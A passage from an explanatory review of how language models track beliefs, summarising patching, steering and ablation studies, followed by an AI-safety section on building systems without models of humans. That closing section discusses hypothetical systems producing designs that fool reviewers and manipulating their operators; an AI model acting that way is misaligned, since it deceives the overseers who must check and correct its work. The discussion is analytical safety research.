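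The model needs a further step when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which Bob couldn't see Carla, so the answer was "unknown", and pasted in the model's activity from a version in which he could. Pasting it into the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer between layers 10 and 23. Pasting it into the question worked only after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, the answer changed only when they pasted it into both.

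A third lookback, which Prakash and colleagues call the visibility lookback, would produce this gap. The model makes two copies of the label for "Bob can see Carla", and if only one is changed, the copies no longer match and the model retrieves nothing. Prakash and colleagues haven't established exactly what this lookback retrieves, but their evidence suggests that it is Carla's label, which would let the model use the record of her actions to answer a question about Bob. Of the three lookbacks, this one is the strongest candidate for being part of theory of mind, because it depends on who has seen what.

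Prakash and colleagues found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B and in the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, but they had chosen these models for being good at the task. Only three of the 15 models they tested scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about who can see whom. The other 12 may work differently. When they added a third character, object and drink, none of the three models could reliably handle who had seen whom.

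They also looked at stories like Noor's, some of which involve false beliefs. The model seemed to use the same kinds of labels in similar layers, but it stored them in different patterns of activity. They regard this result as preliminary. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) adds that labels based on order become less reliable as a text introduces more groups of things to track. It proposes that models also retrieve an item by the name paired with it (the drink that belongs with "Carla") or through a pointer to the item itself.

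### One slot for the value and a separate choice of perspective

Carla's coffee is the only drink in her cup, so the model never has to choose between a belief and a conflicting fact about the same object. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies stories that do require this choice. For example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what colour it actually is.

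Steele and colleagues used a more precise form of patching, which copies only a few directions of the activity at a token. A search procedure finds the directions that best control the answer. They first found directions at the colour word that controlled the model's answers about Anna's belief, then used the same directions on questions about the cup's real colour. The directions changed these answers 89% to 95% as effectively as they changed the answers about belief. The model therefore seems to store believed and real colours in the same format, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot. The result was similar (94%) with materials instead of colours.

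The model selects between belief and reality at the end of the question. The researchers copied a small part of the model's activity from a sentence about someone's belief concerning a different object, of a different colour, into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. In every case, the answer changed to the colour that Anna believed the cup to be. If the copied part had carried a colour, the answer should have changed to the other object's colour. The copied part therefore carried an instruction to use the believed colour, but not the colour itself.

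Steele and colleagues call this part a router. They found a second router that selects the real colour, and each router could perform at most 28% of the other's function. Erasing either router made the model fail at the corresponding kind of question, so the model does use both when it is working normally.

Their experiments also illustrate why a probe isn't enough to show which information a model uses. In one version of Qwen, a probe at the colour word identified perfectly whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. Yet the same directions at that word controlled the answer to both questions about her belief and questions about reality. So the information was present, but the part of the word's representation that determined the answer didn't depend on it.

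Anna's belief is stated outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what she saw. In another set of stories, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only one of them painting. The model has to work out which colour Carol thinks the cup is. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter she had seen, the model's answer changed about 99% of the time. When a belief was stated outright, adding a sentence about what the believer could see hardly changed the model's answer.

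In models without instruction training, the directions that controlled stated beliefs were 74% to 97% as effective at controlling inferred beliefs, and the reverse transfer was similar. In an instruction-trained version of Qwen, transfer was more lopsided, at 47% one way and 89% the other. So the model uses extra computation to infer a belief, but then stores much of the result in the same way as a belief it has read.

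A companion paper by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tests whether the router is specific to beliefs. A flower can be red in reality but purple in a painting, in a dream, yesterday, or if things had been different. The researchers found directions that controlled the answer for one of these contexts and tried them on the others. The average transfer was between 0.71 and 0.89 in three small models, on a scale where 0 means no better than random directions and 1 means as good as on the original context.

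Beliefs were at least as close to hypotheticals as different kinds of context usually were to each other, so they did not stand out. Paintings did, slightly, because directions found with them worked less well in other kinds of context.

Beliefs share a router with paintings and hypotheticals but not with reality. The companion paper's explanation is that the router selects among contexts that depart from reality, while reality is the default. When the prompt was just "The cup is", the models in the first study usually gave the real colour. On this account, the main division inside the model is between how things are and how they are according to some belief, picture, memory or supposition, rather than between minds and the rest of the world.

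### Detecting that something is out of date

In these colour stories, the question is either what Anna thinks or what is true, so its wording shows which value to use. In the food-truck stories of Sahin and colleagues, the question is always where Alice would go to find the truck, so the model has to infer from the story whether her belief still matches the truck's location.

To isolate this step, Sahin and colleagues paired stories that have the same answer for different reasons. In one, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice doesn't see it move, so she would go to Elm Avenue. In the other, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she does see it, so she would go there too. They then took the output of one attention head at the last token of the second story and put it into the run on the first. If the head carries the street name, nothing should change. If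 it carries the information that Alice is up to date, the model should shift towards Juniper Lane, which is where the truck is in the first story but the wrong answer in both.

They repeated this for each of the 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B. The heads that signalled divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35. In other pairs of stories, Alice's belief was either true in both or false in both, and only the correct street changed. The heads that affected which street the model gave were mostly later, in layers 36 to 46. When both changed at once, each head's effect was very close to the sum of its effects in the two separate tests (a correlation of 0.98). So one group of heads seems to detect whether the representation is out of date, and a largely different group seems to retrieve the answer.

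They ran the same tests with photographs and with short Python programs. In Python, "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of a list, so b keeps its old contents when the program later changes a. "b = a" only gives the same list a second name, so b changes too. A copied list is like a photograph of the truck, or like Alice's memory of it.

The sizes of the heads' effects on divergence correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, and at 0.90 between beliefs and code. For retrieving the answer, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.73, respectively. The heads that retrieved Alice's answer were also nearly the same as those that answered a plain question about where something was, in stories where no belief or photograph mattered (correlation 0.92). This is strong evidence that the last stage of answering a false-belief question is mostly ordinary retrieval.

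A model could use the same heads for two tasks but send different signals through them. To test for this, Sahin and colleagues steered 22 of the divergence heads. They calculated one direction from belief stories, one from photograph stories and one from code, then tried each on all three tasks. They measured how far each direction shifted the model's preference between the two possible answers, compared with a random direction of the same size. The table gives each shift as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own direction.

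| Questions about | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The direction from photographs shifted answers about Alice's belief slightly more than the direction from beliefs did. Shuffling the directions among the heads almost eliminated the effect. So the divergence heads seem to carry a signal that beliefs share with photographs and code.

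But each task probably adds something of its own to the shared signal, because the rest of the table shows that the directions don't work equally well on every task. The code direction had less than a quarter of the normal effect on photographs, and the belief direction had about a third of the normal effect on code. The photograph and belief tasks also use stories with the same trucks, streets and events, which might make transfer between them easier.

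### From a changed preference to a changed answer

These shifts are very large. Sahin and colleagues measured them in logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Each logit that one answer gains over another multiplies its relative odds by about 2.7, and the photograph direction changed the difference between the answers by 23 logits. But even a large shift may not change a model's answer if that answer started with a much higher score than the alternative.

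In a separate steering experiment, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activity on false-belief and true-belief stories at layer 41, just before most of the retrieval heads. When they subtracted this difference on false-belief stories, the retrieval heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, and the model's preference shifted by more than 13 logits towards the current location. Yet its accuracy only fell from 96.9% to 94.2%, and a random direction reduced it almost as much, to 94.7%.

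Adding the difference to true-belief stories had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while adding a random direction lowered it to 85.8%. Most of the new errors were the answer that would be right if Alice had missed the move. So adding the signal can make the model treat a well-informed character as mistaken, but subtracting it rarely has the opposite effect. Perhaps the information that Alice is mistaken has already reached other parts of the model by layer 41.

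The researchers also tested whether the signal affects the answer by changing where the retrieval heads attend. They restored these heads' queries to their original values while leaving the steering in place. This undid 21% of the shift in preference on false-belief stories and 58% on true-belief stories. Doing the same to other heads in the same layers undid 5% and 7%. The signal therefore works partly by redirecting the retrieval heads, but much of its effect must come about in some other way.

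The outdated answer was also always the first location in the story, so heads that seem to mark a belief as outdated might only be directing the model to the first location. Sahin and colleagues couldn't rule this out with their stories, but they could vary position independently in Python programs. In those programs, the divergence heads' activity depended much more on whether the list was a copy than on where the answer appeared. Changing the heads' outputs also had nearly the same effect when the answer was at the same position in both programs. This makes an explanation based on position unlikely for code, and less likely for beliefs too, since many of the same heads are involved.

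The code tests also suggest that "divergence" is a slightly inaccurate name for the signal. A copied list can differ from the original in one entry and match it in all the others. The heads distinguished copies from second names for the same list, but after accounting for this, they didn't reliably distinguish entries that had changed from entries that hadn't. The signal may therefore indicate something like a need to use the separate record, rather than that a particular entry is out of date. That would make it more like the router, which also selects a record without specifying its contents.

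### Do the three accounts describe one mechanism?

The three accounts fit together fairly well. As the model reads about Alice, it labels the people, objects and places and binds them together. It also works out whether she saw the truck move. When the model reaches the question, one signal selects her stored view over the truck's current location, and later heads use a lookback to retrieve "Elm Avenue". Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal and the lookback work together like this. Steele and colleagues propose that a lookback supplies the value when the model has to infer a belief, and that their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, though they haven't tested this.

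Nobody has yet shown that the router and the divergence signal are the same thing, and there are reasons to doubt it. The router responds to whether the question is about Anna's view or the facts, while the divergence signal responds to whether Alice's view is out of date when the question stays the same. A model could need the router to select Alice's perspective and then the divergence signal to determine which location belongs to it. All three groups used some version of Qwen2.5-14B, so a researcher could patch the router in that model and see whether the divergence heads respond.

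The accounts also differ on how the model tracks which character holds which belief. In Prakash and colleagues' account, the character's label is part of the address, so Bob and Carla can have separate records. A signal that only selects "stored" or "current" can't distinguish one character's record from another's. Suppose Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue, Carol last saw it on Mill Road, and it is now on Juniper Lane. Both women's beliefs are out of date, but they would go to different streets. Sahin and colleagues used only two possible answers, and they say the next tests should include more candidates or more than one believer.

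A model with only the simpler signal could do well on Alice's story and still repeat the OLMo 2 model's mistake about Marta, who knew where the wine was because she had moved it.

### Where a belief-specific part could still be

The evidence for shared machinery is strongest for the last stages of answering a question. Sahin and colleagues patched attention heads only at the final token, when the model may already have worked out what Alice saw. A photograph shows what was in front of the camera at the time, but Alice's belief depends on where she was, which way she looked and what anyone told her. If a model has a part that deals only with minds, that part could be inferring beliefs from such evidence as the model reads the story. Prakash and colleagues found traces of this inference in the visibility lookback, but they didn't compare it with a matched task about cameras.

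Steele and colleagues provide one hint that even inferred values share a format. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions that controlled inferred beliefs also almost completely controlled values that the model had to infer about a painting. But this is evidence only about how the model stores the result, because separate processes could produce results in the same format.

The final stage might also have parts that serve only beliefs. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 57% of the variation in the heads' effects, so some heads may affect beliefs and photographs differently. In Qwen, 49 heads had a statistically reliable effect on divergence for beliefs, but only 19 did for photographs, so at least 30 of the belief heads had no statistically reliable effect for photographs. Some of those 30 may be specific to beliefs, or the photograph test may have been less sensitive. In Gemma-2-27B, the other model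 that Sahin and colleagues examined, more heads had a reliable effect for photographs (47) than for beliefs (38).

All of these results come from short, regular stories, nearly all about one person's beliefs about the world. Steele and colleagues also have early results for what one character thinks another believes. The model appeared to use the same value slot but a new router, though they showed each of these two findings in only one model.

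It is also unclear whether changing a model's answer about a belief changes everything else it does with that belief. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a rule for sorting objects by colour. One set of directions completely controlled which colour the model reported but had no effect on how it sorted the object. A different set controlled the sorting. But in a second model, changing the reported colour also changed the sorting about half the time. If beliefs work in the same way, an experimenter could make a model give the wrong answer about where Alice thinks the truck is while it still acted on the right one.

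The largest model in these studies has 405 billion parameters, but most of the detailed results come from models with 3 to 70 billion. Steele and colleagues found that stronger commercial models made no errors on their basic stories, but they could use those models only through an interface that doesn't show internal activity. Larger models might rely even more on shared parts, or they might have enough capacity to develop separate parts for beliefs.

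## What else fails when belief tracking is damaged in a language model?

Patching and steering show which parts of a model affect its answers about beliefs, but not whether the model could do everything else without those parts. To test that, researchers have to disable the parts and give the model other tasks. Several groups have done this, and their results depend heavily on how they chose what to damage.

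### Changing a few parameters in every hundred thousand

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that matter most to false-belief stories. They wrote stories in the same format as Kosinski's, some about mistaken characters and some about characters who know the truth. They then estimated how sensitive the model's error on the last token of each story was to each parameter θᵢ:

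sensitivity of θᵢ = average over stories of (∂error / ∂θᵢ)²

A parameter scores highly if a tiny change to it would change the error a lot, in either direction.

When Wu and colleagues altered the highest-scoring parameters, the model got worse at theory of mind, but its perplexity also rose significantly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. They therefore scored every parameter again on ordinary web text and excluded those that also ranked highly on that text. They replaced each remaining parameter with the average value of the unselected parameters in the same part of the model.

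This procedure creates some of the apparent selectivity, because the researchers excluded the parameters that matter most for ordinary text, which should limit the damage to the model's handling of it. They also tried 25 selection sizes for each model, from 0.0002% to 0.005% of the parameters, and reported the one that reduced theory-of-mind scores most. This makes the reported fall look larger than it would have with a size chosen in advance.

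Wu and colleagues tested 15 models on two kinds of false-belief story and six kinds of control story, in which the character knows the truth. The table shows averages of their published scores.

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57% → 26% | 63% → 57% | 6.1 → 7.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-trained | 78% → 80% | 55% → 42% | 8.3 → 8.3 |
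| Qwen2-7B | 39% → 39% | 73% → 51% | 7.1 → 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 15% → 34% | 46% → 40% | 7.5 → 8.2 |
| Average of 14 models, all except Jamba | 41% → 32% | 63% → 50% | about 10% higher |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67% → 68% | 60% → 62% | 7.8 → 7.7 |

The result for Llama-3-8B looks like damage to belief tracking in particular. But in the instruction-trained version, false-belief scores rose slightly while true-belief scores fell by 13 points, so the damage seems to have made that model more likely to treat people as mistaken. True-belief scores fell by more points than false-belief scores in nine of the 14 models, and on average across all 14, both scores fell by about a fifth. This looks more like general trouble with short stories than a loss of belief attribution.

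Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 6.14 to 7.46, which adds 0.28 bits of surprise per token. Few sentences in Wikipedia depend on someone's false belief, so the damage must have made the model worse at predicting other things. Llama-3.2-3B provides the strongest evidence for selective damage on this measure. Its theory-of-mind average fell by nearly eight points, while its perplexity rose only from 7.82 to 7.86.

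Other tests showed damage that was mostly not visible in perplexity. Wu and colleagues asked the models to repeat passages of up to 100 tokens word for word. Most of the damaged models did much worse than the originals, especially on long passages. Most also scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Scores fell most in business ethics, and fell less or even rose in high-school mathematics and general facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models kept their long-term knowledge but lost some of their ability to use what they had just read.

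Analysis of the damage supports this. The 14 models use rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of each token's internal representation according to its position so that attention heads can account for the distance between tokens. The sensitive parameters were concentrated where this encoding produces the strongest activity. Many heads send spare attention to the first token of a text, where it does little harm. In one layer, the damage shifted this attention to other tokens in more than 30% of cases. One head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

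A model that can't reliably look back at the right place in a text will be bad at copying that text. If it also uses the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues described to find a character's belief, it will be bad at false-belief stories too. This connection between the two studies is an inference, but it would explain why the model got worse at copying and at both kinds of story together.

In Jamba-1.5-Mini, the only model without rotary position encoding, none of the 25 selection sizes lowered the average theory-of-mind score. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the missing encoding, but Jamba also replaces many attention layers with layers that compress the preceding text into a running memory. With only one such model, we can't tell which difference matters.

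As a control, the researchers altered the same number of randomly chosen parameters, which had almost no effect on theory of mind or perplexity. This shows that their selection method found important parameters, but not that those parameters are important for beliefs in particular, since altering a few random parameters rarely has much effect on anything. A more informative control would use stories about photographs, or the copying task, to select parameters by the same method, and check whether altering those parameters harms belief tracking just as much.

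### Using a brain-scanning method on models

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the localizer for language models. Neuroscientists use this short brain scan to find regions that respond to stories about beliefs. The adapted version looks for units, the individual numbers in the list that each layer of a model passes to the next. Researchers run the model on target stories, which require the ability of interest, and on control stories, which don't. They select the units whose activity differs most between the two sets, disable them and see which tasks get worse. The team found units that the models needed for language, but their results for theory of mind and other kinds of reasoning were mixed.

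Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried the method on 11 language models. Using ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories from brain-imaging research, they set to zero the 1% of units that responded most. They compared this with disabling the least responsive units and with disabling 15 random selections of units. On three sets of false-belief questions, disabling the supposed theory-of-mind units did not harm performance significantly more than either comparison did.

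A second test cast more doubt on the method. The researchers selected units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic. Disabling these units reduced scores on all three sets of false-belief questions more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did.

The small number of stories may be partly to blame. Suppose a model has 100,000 units and none of them distinguishes beliefs from photographs. About 1,000 units would still pass a statistical test at the 1% level by chance, the same number the researchers would disable. Using more stories wouldn't reduce the number of units that pass by chance, but it would make units with real differences easier to tell apart from them. The negative result therefore counts more against this localizer than against the existence of belief-specific units.

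In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used far more stories. GPT-5 wrote all 1,400 from examples in earlier brain studies. One set contrasted stories about false beliefs and desires with stories about outdated photographs, descriptions of people and objects, and hidden mechanical causes. Another set used economic games. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to one euro and he rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about the offer, and the control question asks how much money he ends up with. Two further sets concerned moral intentions and what speakers mean.

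The researchers took 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and disabled up to 1% of each model's units by setting them to zero. As a control, they disabled the same number of units whose activity differed least between target and control stories. They then tested the models on theory of mind, basic language skills and pragmatics, the ability to understand what someone means beyond their literal words, as with irony.

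Disabling the selected units reduced both theory-of-mind and pragmatics scores. The researchers estimated each effect with a regression, and the figures below are presumably differences in log-odds, the usual scale for that kind of regression. On that scale, a fall of 0.25 would take a language model from 70% correct to about 64.5%. The overall row combines eight ways of selecting units, four of which are also listed separately.

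| Stories used to select the units | Fall in theory of mind | How much more than the control ablation | Fall in basic language skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight methods combined | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 (uncertain) |
| Economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 (uncertain) |
| Moral intentions | 0.19 | −0.11 (uncertain) | 0.08 (uncertain) |
| What speakers mean | 0.14 | −0.05 (uncertain) | 0.03 (uncertain) |

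For theory of mind, the overall margin over the control ablation is only 0.06, or a little over one percentage point for a model that scores 70%. Disabling units that barely distinguished the target stories from the controls caused about three-quarters as much overall harm to theory of mind. The margin for pragmatics was similar, at 0.07. The units selected with economic games and with false-belief stories account for most of these margins.

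"No credible drop" in basic language skills is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers tested these skills with only two sets of questions, one about grammar and the other about whether one sentence follows from another. Their 95% interval for the overall fall, −0.10 to 0.35, includes a fall as large as the one in theory of mind. For the economic-game units, which had by far the largest margin over the control, basic language skills got credibly worse.

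Entity tracking is the most relevant test for separability because it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 13 of the models a description of several boxes and their contents, and asked what was in one of them. Disabling units harmed entity tracking more than it harmed theory of mind or pragmatics for most of the ways of selecting units, including the two that affected theory of mind most. Performance on analogies, such as finding the pair that matches "clothing" and "jacket", dropped less or in a different pattern.

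The harm to entity tracking is striking because photograph stories were among the controls. The researchers were less likely to select a unit that helped equally with outdated photographs and outdated beliefs, since it would have responded similarly to both. The selected units responded differently to mental and non-mental stories, but the models still needed them to keep track of boxes. A part can therefore respond selectively to beliefs without being useful only for beliefs, which also made it difficult to draw conclusions from brain scans.

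This fits the claim that attributing beliefs depends on tracking facts, and Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the two share mechanisms. But the experiment can't show which depends on the other. To find out, someone would have to select units using entity tracking, damage them, and then test belief attribution as well.

### Separate neurons for people and for objects

The strongest evidence for separate parts comes from Han and colleagues, who examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning, nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. In one pair, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model must say how he feels.

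They looked for important neurons, which in this study are components that transform the information at one position in a text, unlike attention heads, which move information between positions. Testing every neuron separately would take far too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each one:

score = (activity when Ali wins − activity when Ali loses) × (how strongly the answer depends on that activity)

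A neuron scores high only if it responds differently to the two problems and influences the answer. A neuron that responds differently to winning and losing but doesn't affect the model's choice between "joyful" and "sad" would score about zero.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons (about 1,300 to 2,500 per model) and disabled them while the model worked on a different task. They disabled the neurons by replacing their activity with what it would have been on the other version of the problem. A model got credit only if it answered both versions of a problem correctly, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

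| Neurons chosen from | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The neurons important for one social task matter about four times as much for other social tasks as for the remaining tasks, and the ratio for physical tasks is similar. Han and colleagues also ran their selection method on GPT-2, an old model that fails most of the reasoning tasks. They found only a broad division between language and reasoning, not separate neurons for people and objects. GPT-2 also represents the meanings of words such as "sad" and "floats", so this result makes it less likely that the method had merely found neurons for such words.

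The social result is the least certain of the four. When the researchers shuffled which tasks counted as social, they got a gap at least as large as the real one 7.4% of the time. In the reverse comparison, disabling neurons from the other domains lowered performance on the social tasks by 3.7 points, about half the drop from disabling social neurons. Shuffling produced a gap that large between the two drops 14.6% of the time. The differences for the other three domains were statistically significant in both comparisons. Social neurons overlapped significantly more with each other than with other neurons, so there is some social specialisation, but its causal effect isn't firmly established.

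Almost none of this evidence concerns beliefs, which is a bigger limitation for our question. Three of the nine social tasks are about emotions, two about moral or social norms, two about relationships and interactions, and one about what people want. In the only task about belief, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside, and the model has to say whether he believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Ali is never mistaken, so a model can answer by working out where the candle is. None of the 46 tasks tests a false belief.

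The ablation also involved very few neurons, so the models remained good at social tasks on average. But it was harsher than switching those neurons off, because it gave them activity that pointed to the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B instead, scores fell by only 1.5 points on other social tasks and 0.6 on tasks in other domains. For physical neurons, the corresponding losses were 3.7 and 0.6. The models clearly had other ways to do most of what the disabled neurons did.

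More extensive damage was less selective. Giving the top 0.05% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B wrong-answer activity lowered scores by 15.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 1.2 points on other tasks, averaged over all four domains. With the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio fell from about 13 to 2.6. Han and colleagues conclude that the most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking. Removing neurons until an ability is gone would therefore probably do much more damage to other abilities than the figures for 0.1% suggest.

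### Can separate neurons and shared heads both be right?

Sahin and colleagues found that language models rely on largely the same attention heads to detect divergence in beliefs, photographs and copied variables in code. Han and colleagues found that formal and social tasks use mostly different neurons. These findings appear to conflict, most sharply for code, which Han and colleagues group with arithmetic and logic.

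The two studies measured different things, however.

| | Han and colleagues | Sahin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Neurons | Attention heads |
| Social material | Mostly emotions, norms, relationships and goals | Characters with true or false beliefs |
| Comparison | Broad domains with different subject matter | Photograph and code tasks with the same structure as the belief task |
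| Intervention | Disabled a few neurons and tested other tasks | Replaced or steered the outputs of heads and measured changes in preference |

Both results could therefore be true of one model. Specialised neurons might supply knowledge about people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition, while shared heads retrieve information that has gone out of date. A question about Alice's trip to find the truck would rely mostly on the shared heads, while a question about how she feels when she finds an empty street would also need the specialised knowledge. This is an inference that fits both sets of results, and nobody has tested it in a single model.

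It also fits the parameter-damage results fairly well. Wu and colleagues' changes were largest in the parameters that attention heads use to match one token with another, and they also impaired copying. The entity-tracking result from Tsvilodub and colleagues also suggests shared mechanisms, but their units combine the outputs of heads and neurons, so it can't show whether heads or neurons are responsible.

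A fairly simple and direct test would be to apply attribution patching to the neurons in Qwen2.5-14B while it answers Sahin and colleagues' belief, photograph and code questions and Han and colleagues' emotion questions. If false beliefs belong with the rest of social reasoning, the neurons used for them should overlap more with the emotion neurons than with the photograph neurons. If the main division is between current and outdated information, they should overlap more with the photograph neurons. Repeating the test on attention heads would show whether neurons and heads really group these tasks differently.

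Even a clear answer wouldn't settle whether belief attribution can be removed on its own. Two tasks can use mostly different neurons but still share a few that both need. Shared heads might also carry belief information in a separate direction, which someone could erase without changing the rest of each head's output. Steele and colleagues erased their models' belief router in this way, but the models use largely the same router for dreams and hypotheticals, so erasing it would probably damage answers about those too.

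### The missing experiment

None of these studies removed belief attribution completely and then measured the effect on all other predictions. A suitable experiment would need a stricter definition of removal, a fair way to sort the test questions and enough questions to detect small losses.

A low score on false-belief stories isn't enough to show removal, because a bias towards the object's real location would also produce one. A better measure is how much the model's answer depends on what the character saw:

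D = P(old location | character missed the move) − P(old location | character saw the move)

D is 1 if a model tracks beliefs perfectly, and 0 if the character's knowledge makes no difference to the answer, whatever the model's bias. Researchers could disable more and more of a model until D reached zero on varied stories, including some with several characters and some where a character learns of the move from a message. They should also test whether the model can predict what characters will do, because it might lose the ability to report a character's belief but still use it to predict actions.

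Another useful test would be to retrain the damaged model briefly on a few false-belief stories. If it relearned to track beliefs much faster than a model learning to do so for the first time, the damage had probably blocked the ability without removing it.

Researchers can sort the test questions using the definition of informational separability. They would write each scenario in two versions, with the same physical events but differences in what someone saw or heard. If the correct prediction changes between versions, it depends on a belief. Alice's route changes, but the truck's fuel use on its way to Juniper Lane does not. The researchers would score the two groups separately, because an overall average could hide a large drop on a few questions about beliefs.

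The belief-independent questions should cover outdated photographs, misleading signs, copied variables, the locations of objects, falling towers and ordinary facts. They should also cover physical facts that the model can learn only from witnesses, and researchers should score these separately. A model that couldn't allow for mistaken witnesses would get some of them wrong, and in a combined score those errors could be mistaken for a general failure to understand objects.

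Showing that an ability is intact takes far more data than showing that it is damaged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89% with the usual statistical test, researchers would need to test the intact and damaged models on about 15,000 questions each. Giving both models the same questions would reduce that number. Researchers would also need to disable equally large parts of the model selected for tasks involving photographs, arithmetic and copying, to see whether any damage of that size has the same effects.

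| When D reaches zero, what else fails? | What this would show about that model |
|---|---|
| Only predictions that depend on beliefs | Belief attribution is separable by removal |
| Photographs, signs and copied variables, but not current locations or physics | Someone can remove belief attribution only together with the handling of other outdated or alternative information |
| Entity tracking and physical prediction as well | This way of damaging the model doesn't separate belief attribution from the world model |

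Removing belief tracking from a model even once without damaging how it models the world would prove that the two are separable in that model. A failed attempt would prove much less, because the researchers might have succeeded if they had chosen more precisely which parts to remove.

An obvious first test is to disable the 22 divergence heads that Sahin and colleagues steered in Qwen2.5-14B. If the model depends on their shared signal, this should impair answers about beliefs, photographs and copied lists together. Accuracy on questions about where the truck is now should fall much less, since the model answers those mostly with later heads. But disabling these heads may not bring D to zero, since subtracting a similar signal at a later layer hardly lowered the model's score on false-belief questions.

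## Could a capable AI be built without models of human minds?

It is hard to disable belief tracking in a finished model without side effects, so developers might prefer to build a capable system that never learns much about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that more people should work on this. They use "human model" to mean any model of what people want or approve of, or of how people think and behave. That covers much more than belief attribution, but a system could hardly predict how people will judge its work without some idea of what they believe.

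### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant worry most that an AI system's work may be harder to check if the system models people. Suppose a city asks a system to design its public transport, and engineers review the design. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows only about transport, but a system that also knows what impresses reviewers may produce designs that look better than they are. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

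As a hypothetical example, suppose 60 of every 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 54 of the 62 approved designs are good, or 87%. If the system has learned to make bad designs persuasive, and reviewers approve 80% of those, only 54 of the 86 approved designs are good, or 63%.

Leaving out human models reduces the risk that a system will fool its reviewers, but doesn't remove it. If engineers keep adjusting a system until they can find nothing wrong with its designs, they may end up selecting one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because engineers apply it only occasionally, while a system that models its reviewers can aim for their approval all the time.

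They also think bugs are more dangerous in a system that represents what people want. If a developer gets a sign wrong, so that the system pursues the opposite of its goal, the result could be much worse when the goal involves human preferences than when it involves solving puzzles. OpenAI later had a bug like this while training a language model on human ratings. The company had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

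A system with a good psychological model of its operators would also be better able to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant say that a system with accurate models of people is close to one that manipulates people. One critic replied that a police analyst could train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and that this program would not be close to committing the perfect crime. The warning therefore seems more convincing for systems that plan than for those that only predict.

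Two further concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. A system that predicts agents might also develop agents inside itself, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models raise this risk only slightly.

An AI built without models of human minds could be hard to direct toward what people want, because people's preferences are the main source of information about what a system should do, and developers who write out a goal by hand usually leave out something they care about. Such a system might learn to prove theorems or manufacture things atom by atom, but it would still be unclear how to use those abilities to make the future better. Systems that model people may also perform better at many tasks.

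### Shah's replies and Garrabrant's answer

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks the loss of usefulness is decisive. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things a system might do, so 20 bits pick out one behaviour in about a million. The most useful systems will have the most of this information. Shah argues that a system with enough of it must understand people very well, even if nobody set out to give it a model of humans.

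A less useful system could still matter if its developers used it early to prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. But this would take an enormous plan, and the system would have to help without being able to consider how society would react. A government's response to a new factory, for example, depends on what it thinks the factory is for. Shah concludes that people would have to devise the plan themselves, and that the system could contribute only something narrow, such as a powerful new technology.

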